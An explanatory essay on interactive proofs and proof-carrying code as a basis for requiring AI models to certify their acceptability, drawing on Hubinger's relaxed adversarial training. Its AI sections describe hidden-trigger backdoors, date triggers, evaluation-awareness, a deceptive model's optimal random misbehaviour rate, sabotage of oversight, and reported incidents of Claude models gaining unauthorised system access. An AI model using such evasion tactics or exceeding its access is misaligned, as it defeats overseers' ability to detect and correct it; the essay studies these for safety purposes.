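# Requiring AI models to prove that they are acceptable

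## Certificates, provers and verifiers

A certificate is evidence that accompanies a claim and makes the claim easier to check than to establish from scratch. Some AI safety researchers want an overseer to refuse any model, or any output of a model, that comes without a certificate that a weaker but trusted checker can verify. The more familiar approach is to list the ways a model might fail and test for each, which does nothing about failures that nobody thought to list. Requiring certificates puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, but the requirement is useful only if training can produce models that meet it.

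The vocabulary comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or communication a problem needs. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198". The prover is the strong, untrusted party that makes the claim and supplies the evidence. In the AI setting, the prover is usually the model. The verifier is the weaker, trusted party that checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the claim. Goldreich points out in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (2008) that a verifier that trusted the prover would need no proof.

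*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) begins with three requirements for any proof procedure. It should be possible to prove a true theorem, it should be impossible to prove a false one, and checking a proof should be quick, however long the prover took to find it. The formal versions of the first two requirements are called completeness and soundness.

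### Completeness and soundness

Write V for the verifier, and let c and s be two small error probabilities.

- Completeness: there is an honest prover P such that, for every true claim, Pr[V accepts after dealing with P] ≥ 1 − c.
- Soundness: for every prover P′ and every false claim, Pr[V accepts after dealing with P′] ≤ s.

Completeness needs only one prover that succeeds, whereas soundness has to hold against every prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) allows the dishonest prover unlimited computing power and knowledge of the verifier's code. The probabilities are taken over the coin tosses made during the check, not over claims, so the bound s applies to each false claim separately, including one chosen by an adversary.

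The two errors must also add up to less than 1, as *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) requires in its definition. A verifier that ignored the evidence and accepted every claim with probability p would reject true claims with probability 1 − p and accept false ones with probability p, so its errors would add up to exactly 1. A sum below 1 means that the evidence affects the verifier's decisions.

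Finally, the verifier has to be efficient, which in this literature usually means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. Amit and colleagues add that it should do less work than the honest prover, since otherwise it could do the computation itself and would not need the prover.

### A worked certificate: the greatest common divisor

Suppose a prover claims that gcd(252, 198) = 18, meaning that 18 is the largest whole number that divides both 252 and 198. As its certificate it sends two more numbers, 4 and −5. The verifier makes two checks:

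1. 18 divides both numbers: 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18.
2. The coefficients produce 18: 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18.

Both checks pass, so the verifier accepts. The first check shows that 18 is a common divisor. The second shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18.

A dishonest prover that claims the answer is 6 passes the first check, since 6 divides both numbers. To pass the second, it needs whole numbers a and b with 252a + 198b = 6. But 252a + 198b = 18 × (14a + 11b), which is always a multiple of 18, and 6 is not. No such coefficients exist, so extra computing power cannot help the prover find them. An answer that is too large fails the first check instead. For example, the prover can reach 36 with the coefficients 8 and −10, but 36 does not divide 198.

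| Claimed gcd | Coefficients sent | Divides both numbers? | Coefficients give the claimed value? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4, −5 | yes | yes | accept |
| 6 | any | yes | never | reject |
| 36 | 8, −10 | no | yes | reject |
| 18 | 3, −5 | yes | no, they give −234 | reject |

The last row shows a true claim with a faulty certificate. A rejection therefore means only that the prover has not proved its claim, which may still be true.

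An honest prover finds the coefficients with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a chain of divisions with remainder. Here the divisions are 252 = 198 + 54, 198 = 3 × 54 + 36 and 54 = 36 + 18, and working backwards through them gives 4 and −5. Larger numbers can need a much longer chain, but the verifier still does only two multiplications, an addition and two divisibility tests, by Amit and colleagues' count. The verifier uses no randomness and never errs, so c and s are both 0.

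### What random questions add

Some claims have no obvious certificate of this kind, typically claims that something does not exist. One example involves graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling. To prove that they are not, it would have to rule out every relabelling, and a graph with 20 points has about 2.4 × 10^18 of them. As of Goldreich's 2008 survey of the field, nobody knew of a short written proof that would work for every non-isomorphic pair.

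Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson got around this in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* with an interactive proof, in which the verifier asks randomised questions before deciding. Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Each has six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point. The verifier privately tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels at random, sends the shuffled graph to the prover, and asks which one it started from. An honest prover follows the lines to see whether they make one loop or two, and always answers correctly.

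Suppose instead that the claim is false and both graphs are hexagons with different labels. A randomly shuffled copy of the first then has exactly the same distribution as a randomly shuffled copy of the second. The graph that reaches the prover contains no information about the coin, and no amount of computing power lets the prover do better than guess. It answers correctly half the time. (With six points the verifier could settle the matter alone, of course. With large graphs the prover may face an enormous computation while the verifier still only shuffles labels and compares one answer with one coin.)

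An error probability of one half is far too high, but repeating the round with fresh coin flips reduces it quickly. The verifier accepts only if the prover gets every round right, so a cheating prover passes k rounds with probability at most 2^−k. That is about one in a million for 20 rounds and about one in a trillion for 40. The flips must be independent because a prover that guessed right once would pass any number of repeats of the same question.

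An honest prover never makes a mistake here, so repetition doesn't make it more likely to be rejected. If an honest prover sometimes makes mistakes and must pass every round, one that passes each round 99% of the time will pass all 20 rounds only about 82% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues mention the standard remedy, which is to repeat the test many times and take the majority vote.

Interaction adds nothing unless the verifier tosses coins to choose its questions. A prover can predict every question that a deterministic verifier will ask, so it could write out all its answers beforehand and send them as an ordinary certificate. Goldreich also shows that some small chance of error is unavoidable, because interactive proofs with a soundness error of exactly zero can prove nothing that written certificates cannot. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the verifier need not trust the prover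 or know its program, so long as it trusts its own coin tosses.

The theorem IP = PSPACE states that an efficient verifier can use interactive proofs to check exactly those claims that a computer could decide with memory polynomial in the length of the claim, given unlimited time. These claims are widely believed to form a much larger class than those with short written certificates. However, the honest prover may need an astronomical amount of computation, which is a drawback if the prover has to be a real machine.

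A doubly efficient interactive proof also requires the honest prover to run in polynomial time and the verifier to do far less work than the computation it checks. Goldreich's *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (2017) requires the verifier to run in time almost linear in the length of the claim, and the proof must remain sound against any cheating prover, even one with unlimited computing power. One example is the claim that a network contains no group of t points that are all linked to one another. With 1,000 points and t = 5, checking every group would take about 8 trillion checks, whereas the verifier's work is roughly proportional to the size of the network. Doubly efficient proofs reduce the verifier's work, but they cover only claims that the verifier could check alone in polynomial time.

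### One answer, average behaviour, every input

When the claim is about an AI model, it matters a great deal what exactly the certificate covers.

A certificate may cover a single answer, as the gcd certificate does. Someone who accepts it can rely on that answer but learns nothing about the next one. Self-proving models, which learn to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that it is correct, also prove answers one at a time. Such certificates can make even a faulty model usable. If the user discards every answer that fails the check, a wrong answer to any question gets through with probability at most s, though the user may often end up with no answer.

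It may instead cover the model's average behaviour, for example that its error rate on inputs drawn from some population is within two percentage points of the best in its class. PAC verification checks claims like this with the help of an untrusted prover. But a model that is right on 99.9% of a million equally likely inputs is still wrong on a thousand of them, and an adversary who chooses the inputs can pick those.

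A claim about a model may also cover its behaviour on every input in some set, so that a single exception makes the claim false. The claim that a model is acceptable, meaning that it never behaves catastrophically, has this form. This kind of claim is the hardest to support, because the set is normally far too large for anyone to test every input.

Soundness is a property of the verifier, but it is easily mistaken for a guarantee about the model because its definition also contains the words "for every". A model can often be wrong even if the verifier never accepts a false claim. In Amit and colleagues' work, the verifier's guarantee holds on every input, while the models' success in producing proofs holds only on average.

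### Scores, confidence and explanations

Other kinds of evidence, such as benchmark scores, can look like certificates. Amit and colleagues imagine a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score estimates average behaviour, and this question may be among the 10% that the model gets wrong. Computing the score also required somebody to have the right answers already, whereas the gcd verifier needs no answer key.

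The model might add that it is 95% sure, but a dishonest prover can attach that number to a false claim as easily as to a true one. A verifier that accepted every claim with a stated confidence above 90% would therefore have a soundness error of 1. Even if the model is honest and well calibrated, on average one in twenty of the answers it gives with 95% confidence will be wrong.

The soundness error bounds the chance that a verifier accepts a false claim. It is not a confidence level, because it doesn't give the chance that an accepted claim is false. If a verifier with a soundness error of one in a million checks a million false claims, it can be expected to accept about one. For a model that produces outputs on that scale, 20 rounds may be too few.

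The student could also ask for an explanation. Amit and colleagues warn that the model may argue convincingly for a wrong answer (a failure of soundness) or fail to argue convincingly for a right one (a failure of completeness). When a reader judges an argument in prose, there is no known bound on either error. If the model writes the same argument in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before, the argument can serve as a certificate.

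### Rewarding accepted certificates

Because a verifier takes little compute to run, it can supply the reward in training. The model answers a question and provides a certificate, the verifier checks both, and the training algorithm makes accepted outputs more likely. In the gcd case, 18 with the coefficients 4 and −5 receives a reward, while 18 with wrong coefficients receives none, although a scheme that checked only the answer would have rewarded it. Amit and colleagues call this method reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, and they describe the now common reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an implementation of it. The verifier returns only a single bit, so a model that never produces an acceptable certificate has nothing to learn from. Amit and colleagues suggest first training the model on examples of certificates that the verifier accepted. The method also depends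 heavily on soundness, because if the verifier accepts some false claims, the model can learn to make them.

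## The argument for rejecting models that cannot show they are acceptable

The gcd verifier works because the claim it checks has an exact meaning. A rule that rejects models without certificates also needs a claim for the certificates to support, and the usual candidate is that the model is acceptable. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, takes the term from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and adopts his two conditions for it:

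- If a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, its developers can be content with it.
- Requiring a model to behave acceptably at all times does not make a hard training problem much harder.

A stricter definition of "acceptable" makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder. Suppose a company trains a model to manage its servers. If "acceptable" meant "never makes a mistake", the first condition would hold, but the second would fail because nobody knows how to train a model that never errs. If it meant only "never deletes the database", training might be easy, but the model could still switch off its own monitoring. A useful definition lies between these two, so that a model can honestly misdiagnose a fault, or fail to do anything useful, and still be acceptable. Hubinger suggests that acceptability might include corrigibility (not resisting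 correction), non-deception, or myopia (concern only with the immediate step).

An acceptable model can still do harm. An honest mistake in a chemical plant could kill people, so acceptability is no reason to put a model in charge of one.

The argument for rejecting any model that cannot show it is acceptable has five premises:

1. Any list of a model's failures will be incomplete, and ordinary testing cannot make up for the gaps.
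2. An overseer does not have to detect bad models, provided that bad models cannot convince it that they are good.
3. Behaving acceptably is easier than performing well.
4. Some competitive model can show the overseer that it is acceptable.
5. Training can reach such a model without first producing one that deceives the overseer.

The case against relying on tests is strong. The claims about what training can produce are much less well supported, and if they are false, the rule might reject every model worth using.

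### Searching for failures

The usual way to remove failures is adversarial training. An adversary, either a person or another model, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. The developers penalise the model for the failures found, and the adversary searches again. If the adversary eventually stops finding failures, the developers hope that none remain.

As an illustration, Christiano supposes that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The 25th failure then takes a little over a year and the 35th about a thousand years, so a thousand times as much computing power would find only about ten more failures. The world is far more varied than any training procedure, so deployment will expose failures that the adversary never found. The real search time could grow faster or slower than in this example.

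*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) applied the method to a classifier meant to filter out text completions that described injuries. People searched for completions that the classifier wrongly let through, some of them using a software tool. Adversarial training tripled the time they needed without the tool and doubled it with the tool, but people with the tool could still find such a completion in 26 minutes, up from 13.

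Searchers can also look in the wrong place. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from a set of transcripts that the first search had overlooked. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. This result is reassuring about incidents of this kind, which Anthropic by then knew to look for.

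Some failures can't be found by any search of this sort. Hubinger borrows an example from Christiano about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. Imagine a model that behaves perfectly until its input contains those two primes. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but an adversary can't trigger the failure without factoring the number. If someone later publishes the factors, the model may well come across them in deployment.

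The example still holds. RSA-2048 remained unfactored on 1 December 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks factoring records. The record was RSA-896, an 896-bit number that an Anthropic researcher factored in September with Claude's help (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The website estimates that factoring RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work. Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) found no public evidence that anyone had.

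Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model with such a peculiar trigger, but any condition that is easier to recognise than to fake would also work. The date is a more natural trigger, because text written after training looks different from text written before it. A tester can type in a false date, but will struggle to invent a convincing week of future news to go with it.

### How far clean tests go

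A developer might answer that a complete list of failures is unnecessary if failures are rare, and that testing can establish how rare they are. Suppose that the model behaves acceptably on each use with unknown probability p, independently of every other use, and that before any tests all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

1. After n tests without a failure, high values of p have become more likely. The probability density of p is now (n + 1)p^n.
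2. For any given p, the next m uses all go well with probability p^m. Averaging this over the new density gives ∫₀¹ (n + 1)p^(n+m) dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).
3. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1).

| Clean tests (n) | Further uses (m) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
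| 1 million | 100 million | 99% |

If a model passes as many tests as the number of times people will later use it, there is still an even chance that it will fail in use. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 99 clean tests for every later use. Hubinger concludes that a developer is likely to be fairly safe if the model is used far fewer times than it was tested, but that this condition is hard to meet.

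The risk of disaster is lower if it takes several failures to cause one. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least k failures is roughly (m/(n + m))^k. With as many uses as tests, the chance is 50% for at least one failure, 25% for at least two and about 0.1% for at least ten. The risk is not reduced where a single act could do irreversible damage.

The uniform prior is pessimistic, as Hubinger acknowledges. An overseer with good reason to think failures are rare could start from a more favourable prior and need fewer tests. But much of the overseer's confidence would then depend on that reason, which would itself need checking.

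Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because it fails if the model can distinguish tests from real use. The model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 could pass a trillion tests, and the formula would still not apply to it. This is also a practical worry. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of the dangers from its own models, lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

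Even a deceptive model that cannot recognise tests could misbehave at random, rarely enough to have a good chance of passing them. If it behaves well with probability p on each use, its best choice of p maximises p^n(1 − p^m), the probability that it passes all n tests and then misbehaves at least once in m uses. Setting the derivative to zero gives p^m = n/(n + m). If such a model passes the tests, it then misbehaves at least once in the m uses with probability m/(n + m), almost the same as the figure from the uniform prior.

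### An overseer that starts out unsure

An adversary that cannot factor RSA-2048 can still describe an input that contains the factors. Christiano's relaxed form of adversarial training makes use of this. The adversary supplies a description, called a pseudo-input, and an overseer estimates how the model would behave on inputs that fit it. In Hubinger's version the overseer is typically a human who can consult the model itself. The risk from a description is

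P(a fitting input turns up in deployment) × P(the model then behaves unacceptably).

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear. It cannot tell what the model would do with them, so it puts the chance of unacceptable behaviour in that case at 20%. This makes the overall chance of unacceptable behaviour from this case 0.2%. If the overseer tolerates a chance of at most one in a million, it rejects the model, even though it has found nothing wrong.

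This overseer will accept the model only if evidence lowers the probability of a hidden trigger from 20% to 0.01%. A clean test record can't lower it, because a model with the trigger would have the same record. Suppose instead that the evidence comes from inspecting the model's internal workings, and that an acceptable model always passes the inspection, while a model with the trigger passes with probability q. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the 20% to 0.2q/(0.2q + 0.8), which is below 0.01% only if q is less than about 1 in 2,500. This q corresponds to the soundness error in an interactive proof.

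If models must prove that they are acceptable, the overseer does not have to catch a model behaving unacceptably. It can stay unsure about a model until the model is transparent enough that any unacceptable behaviour would have been visible. The adversary's job also becomes easier, because it only has to point to a plausible failure that nobody has ruled out, and an opaque model will have many of these.

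However, the overseer must know how good its own tools are. If it believes that q is 1 in 10,000 when a capable model can fake a pass half the time, it will confidently accept a bad model. Unlike the chance of cheating in the two-graphs proof, q is not bounded by a theorem. It depends on how well transparency tools withstand deliberate deception. Hubinger therefore separately requires the overseer to be well calibrated, so that when it thinks the risk is below its limit, the risk really is.

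An unacceptable model could also sabotage a review that relies on its help. Hubinger suggests using an older copy of the model for oversight, from a point in training when developers still trusted it. The older copy searches the later versions for the step at which unacceptable behaviour first appeared, and training resumes from just before that step. This works only if a model takes longer to learn to deceive the older copy than the gap in training between the two.

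### The cost of behaving acceptably

A model that does nothing is acceptable, so acceptability alone is easy to achieve. The argument's premise is that an acceptable model can also perform well. One reason to believe this is that most tasks can be done in many ways, only a few of which are catastrophic.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* provides some experimental support. It found that a very conservative filter did not significantly reduce the quality of the text that got through. But this was one narrow task, and a writer who has to avoid describing injuries still has plenty to write about. An agent that has to find security holes or win a negotiation may have fewer acceptable options.

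Hubinger expects almost any safe system to include some reward for acceptability during training, but doubts that this is enough, even if acceptability is easy to achieve. The reward gives only an average-case guarantee, and only while deployment resembles training. A model that plans internally might also have learned an objective that merely coincided with the reward in training, and it may pursue that wrong objective just as competently in a new situation. Or a model might behave well in training because doing so prevents training from changing its objective. In each case, developers could see perfect scores for acceptability and still end up with an unacceptable model.

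### Whether a good model can prove that it is good

An overseer that rejects by default will also reject good models whose workings it cannot understand. The model that manages the company's servers may contain no hidden trigger, but if it is opaque, the overseer's estimate stays at 20%. Hubinger therefore asks for a model that is verifiably acceptable, meaning that it is acceptable and has some way to convince the overseer that it is. The model must also be competitive and not too difficult to find through training. Hubinger considers the existence of such a model the most critical condition.

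A proof system is complete if every true claim has a proof. The counterpart here is that every acceptable model can show it is acceptable. For example, every true claim about a greatest common divisor has coefficients that prove it. An acceptable model may have no equivalent proof. Whether it has one also depends on the overseer, because better inspection tools could make a model verifiably acceptable without any change to the model.

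The main ground for hope is that an acceptable model should help. It has nothing to hide, and training can reward it for being easy to understand. Developers can also choose an architecture that is easier to inspect, or build better tools for examining a finished model. Hubinger expects that some combination of these will be necessary. The overseer would want to know several things about the model:

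- what the model knows about the world, including knowledge that does not appear in its output
- which factors its decisions depend on most
- how it would behave in situations that nobody can stage, such as meeting the factors of RSA-2048
- what it is aiming for, if it searches over possible plans.

One possible design would divide the model into a part that represents the world, a part that searches for plans and a part that holds the objective. The overseer would check that the objective is the intended one and that the other parts do not favour any particular set of values. Another design would use a model that only predicts and has no objective, leaving decisions to a human who studies what the model has learned about the world. Hubinger worries that this second design might not keep up with models that act for themselves.

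Neither design shows that the premise is true. The most capable models may be inherently hard to understand, in which case an overseer that requires transparency would have to settle for weaker models. Checking how a network behaves on every possible input is computationally hard in general. A theorem can settle the question for some simple classes of function, but large language models are far more complex. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, reported that research on the internal mechanisms of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. Hubinger himself thinks the approach has little chance of working if no adequate method of transparency exists.

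### Getting there without passing through deception

Even if a verifiably acceptable model exists, training still has to find it. Training changes a model in small steps, and one of those steps might produce a model that can fool the overseer. After that, the overseer's approval would no longer be evidence that the model is acceptable.

Hubinger has analysed this problem with three properties that a model may or may not have:

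- S: the model is not catastrophic. For example, it does not deceive its overseer.
- A: the model satisfies the condition that the overseer is checking for.
- O_A: the overseer believes that the model satisfies A.

A is a stand-in for S, chosen because it should be easier to check. Myopia is Hubinger's standard example. Deceiving an overseer usually means behaving well now to gain something later, and a myopic model gives no weight to later gains. If that reasoning is right, a myopic model will not be deceptive.

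A good choice of A has to meet six conditions:

1. Basic acceptability: every model that satisfies A also satisfies S.
2. Basic oversight: if a model satisfies S and the overseer believes that it satisfies A, then it does satisfy A.
3. Buffer: no single step of training takes a model from the region where S, A and O_A all hold to a catastrophic one.
4. Oversight gradient: whenever a model is in the buffer, training moves it away from the catastrophic region.
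5. Performance competitiveness: the best model that passes the check is not much worse than the best non-catastrophic model.
6. Training competitiveness: adding the check does not make training much harder.

Three yes-or-no properties allow eight combinations. The basic acceptability condition excludes two of them and the basic oversight condition excludes one, which leaves five.

| S | A | O_A | What the model is like | Region |
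|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | acceptable, and the overseer can tell | effective |
| yes | yes | no | acceptable, but the overseer is not convinced | buffer |
| yes | no | no | harmless, but fails the condition | buffer |
| no | no | no | catastrophic, and the overseer rejects it | danger |
| no | no | yes | catastrophic, and the overseer approves it | danger |

The basic oversight condition covers only models that satisfy S. It requires nothing of the overseer when a model is catastrophic, because such a model may be trying to fool the overseer. Safety therefore depends on keeping training out of the danger region.

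Suppose A is myopia and a model has begun to give some weight to rewards a few steps ahead. It no longer satisfies A, but it is not yet deceiving anyone, so the overseer can still examine it reliably. Training follows the gradient, the direction of parameter change that most increases the overseer's approval, which should lead this model back towards myopia.

Relying on the gradient to correct a model that has started to deceive would be a mistake, even if the overseer has noticed. When a model deceives poorly, the quickest way to win more approval may be to deceive better. The developers would see the problem appear and then disappear, just as if training had fixed it. This is also why Hubinger prefers to check for something like myopia rather than for deception. A check for deception has nothing to detect until deception has begun, and a model that passes it may still become deceptive later.

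The buffer condition may be the hardest to confirm. Early in training a model is likely to be clumsy at deception, so the overseer catches every attempt and the buffer appears to work. A more capable model might hide its deception from the first attempt and cross from the effective region to the danger region in a single step. Small changes in parameters can sometimes cause large changes in behaviour, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* acknowledges that models' capabilities and propensities might also change suddenly with scale. A wider buffer would help, but it would exclude more harmless models, some of which may be the best performers.

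Training must also start outside the danger region, whatever property the overseer checks. A network with random parameters is very unlikely to be deceptive, because deception requires some understanding of the training process. Developers have less assurance when they start with an already capable language model and try to make it safe afterwards. Stating the six conditions makes the problem more precise, but does not show that myopia or any other property meets all of them.

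### When the developer carries the burden

Many people have argued that AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe. This is a different proposal from Hubinger's, and either could succeed without the other.

*Affirmative safety* describes a version in which regulators set a maximum level for each kind of risk and developers must show that they stay below it. For example, the limit for a widespread loss of control over AI might be 1 in 100,000. The evidence could come from a model's behaviour, internal workings or training, or from the company's security practices and emergency plans. Here the company is the prover and a regulator is the verifier, whereas in Hubinger's scheme the model itself has to convince an overseer during training, and is changed if it fails. A company might satisfy a regulator with good security even if its model cannot show that it is acceptable.

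Critics object that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like, so a strict rule would amount to a ban on AI development. It might also hold back careful companies while careless ones continue elsewhere. Supporters can reply that regulators may accept strong evidence that falls short of proof. That makes the rule workable, but somebody has to judge how convincing the evidence is, and the chance of accepting an unacceptable model is unknown.

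Anthropic's case on misalignment in its August 2026 report, for example, consists of eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the July 2026 models was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted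 nothing.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's case on the separate risk of AI automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

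Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities will be harder to defend as models become more capable. As developers become less able to rely on limits on what a model can do covertly, they will need more evidence that the model itself is acceptable.

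## Proof-carrying code

Operating-system designers faced a simpler version of this problem in the 1990s. Applications can run faster if they install small pieces of code inside the kernel, the core program that controls the machine. But code inside the kernel can overwrite anything, so it is dangerous to install code from an untrusted source. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed proof-carrying code, which the kernel accepts only if it comes with a formal proof that it is safe to run. The application is the prover and the kernel is the verifier, and the proof covers every input that the code could receive.

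A digital signature could not replace the proof, because it shows only who produced the code, and people can sign unsafe code too.

### From program to formula

The host, which here is the kernel, first publishes a safety policy with three parts:

- a precondition, which states what the host guarantees when it calls the code, such as which memory addresses the code may read
- a set of axioms and proof rules for logic and machine arithmetic
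- a generator that turns any program into a logical formula, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, no run of the program can break the policy.

The policy can also include a postcondition, which must hold when the program finishes.

The generator works backwards from the end of the program. If Q is the condition that must hold after an instruction, these rules give the condition that must hold before it:

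| Instruction | Condition before it |
|---|---|
| set r to e | Q, with e in place of r |
| load r from address e | e is readable, and Q holds with the contents of e in place of r |
| if the test is true, jump to L | if the test is true, the condition at L; if not, Q |
| return | the postcondition |

The producer runs the generator, proves the resulting formula and ships the proof with the code. The host runs the generator itself on the code it received and checks that the proof is valid for that formula. If it is, the host can run the code as often as it likes without further checks.

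### A loop that reads an array

Working backwards round a loop would never end, so the producer must supply an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* cuts each loop at its invariant and treats the pieces as separate loop-free programs.

Suppose the host lets a program add up an array of n numbers stored at addresses a, a + 1 and so on. The precondition states that n ≥ 0 and that address a + j is readable whenever 0 ≤ j < n. There is no postcondition. The producer sends this program:

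```
    i = 0
    s = 0
L:  if i = n, go to D
    s = s + memory[a + i]
    i = i + 1
    go to L
D:  return s
```

If n is 4, the program may read a to a + 3, and a + 4 may belong to somebody else. The program must therefore have 0 ≤ i < n at every read, but it only tests whether i equals n. The producer fills the gap with the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n. (Strictly, the invariant also repeats the precondition, which stays true because the loop never changes a or n.) The verification condition then has three parts:

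1. On entry, i is 0, so the invariant requires 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n. This follows from n ≥ 0.
2. On each pass, if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i ≠ n, then a + i must be readable and the invariant must still hold for i + 1. The two assumptions give i < n, so the precondition makes a + i readable. They also give i + 1 ≤ n, and since n fits in a register, i + 1 cannot overflow.
3. On exit, the program must satisfy the postcondition, and there is none.

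The host only needs to check that each step of this argument follows from the proof rules, not find the argument itself. It also does not have to trust the invariant. If the producer had offered only 0 ≤ i, the second part would have had no proof, because i could already be larger than n. A false invariant would fail on entry.

### When someone alters the code or the proof

Anyone who handles the package on its way to the host could change it. Necula and Lee argue that the host will either notice the change or come to no harm from it.

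| Change | What the host finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The loop now stops at n + 1, with the old proof | The formula has changed and the proof does not match it | reject |
| The loop now stops at n + 1, with a new invariant and proof | The formula requires a + n to be readable, which nobody can prove | reject |
| The code is unchanged but the proof is damaged | The proof is invalid | reject |
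| The program subtracts instead of adding, with the old proof | The formula is the same, because it never mentions s | accept |
| A different safe program with its own valid proof | The proof matches the new formula | accept |

In the fourth row, the program returns the wrong sum, but the host still accepts the program. The policy protects the host's memory but does not guarantee that the program does what its producer or users wanted.

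### Packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, short routines that look at each incoming network packet and decide whether an application should receive it. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It allowed only forward jumps, so every filter had to finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor:

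| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. On 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network, the proved filters ran faster than every alternative tested. The standard Berkeley Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, was about ten times slower. Filters in the safe subset of the language Modula-3 took about twice as long. The proved filters were about 25% faster than filters made safe by software fault isolation, which inserts checks before memory operations. The fault-isolated filters could read a whole 2,048-byte block around the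 packet, which gave them an advantage in the comparison.

The proofs could use facts that the other methods could not. For example, the precondition included a minimum packet length of 64 bytes, so a filter could read the first few fields without checking the length. Programmers could not express this minimum to the compiler in Modula-3's type system.

The host has to spend time checking each proof once, before the filter runs. The TCP filter ran fast enough to recover that time after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley filter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took only about half a minute.

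Producing the proofs was much harder than checking them. The theorem prover needed 5 to 10 seconds per filter, thousands of times longer than the check, and sometimes got stuck until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic. None of the four filters contained a loop. Necula and Lee also produced a proof for a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, which ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version. But they had to write the loop's invariant by hand, which they considered the main obstacle to automatic proofs.

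The scheme is sound but not complete in practice. No algorithm can find a proof for every safe program, so the host will reject some safe programs. A producer that cannot find a proof can add a run-time check, such as a test that i < n before each read. The check makes the program slightly slower but the proof easy.

Linux's eBPF system analyses each kernel extension inside the kernel instead of requiring a proof from the extension's producer. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) report in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* that this analysis also rejects some safe extensions.

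### What the host still trusts

The host does not have to trust the producer, the compiler or the theorem prover. What remains is the trusted computing base, the set of components in which a bug could let unsafe code through:

- The proof checker, which was about five pages of C.
- The generator, which has to describe correctly what each instruction does.
- The axioms, since one false axiom can make false formulas provable. Necula admits to having chosen the arithmetic rules "a bit haphazardly".
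- The processor, which has to behave like the idealised machine in the policy.

The list grew when Necula applied the method to code that works with data from the language ML, because the policy then also contained typing rules. One rule lets a program read both v and v + 1 if address v holds a pair of values. Necula proved that the rules were sound, but outside the system, where the host could not check the proof.

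*A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felty, 2000) removed typing rules from the trusted base, an approach known as foundational proof-carrying code. It defines "v holds a pair" to mean, among other things, that addresses v and v + 1 are readable. The typing rule for pairs follows from this definition, so the producer can prove it as a lemma and the host can check it like any other step. Producers can use different languages and type systems without any change to the host's policy.

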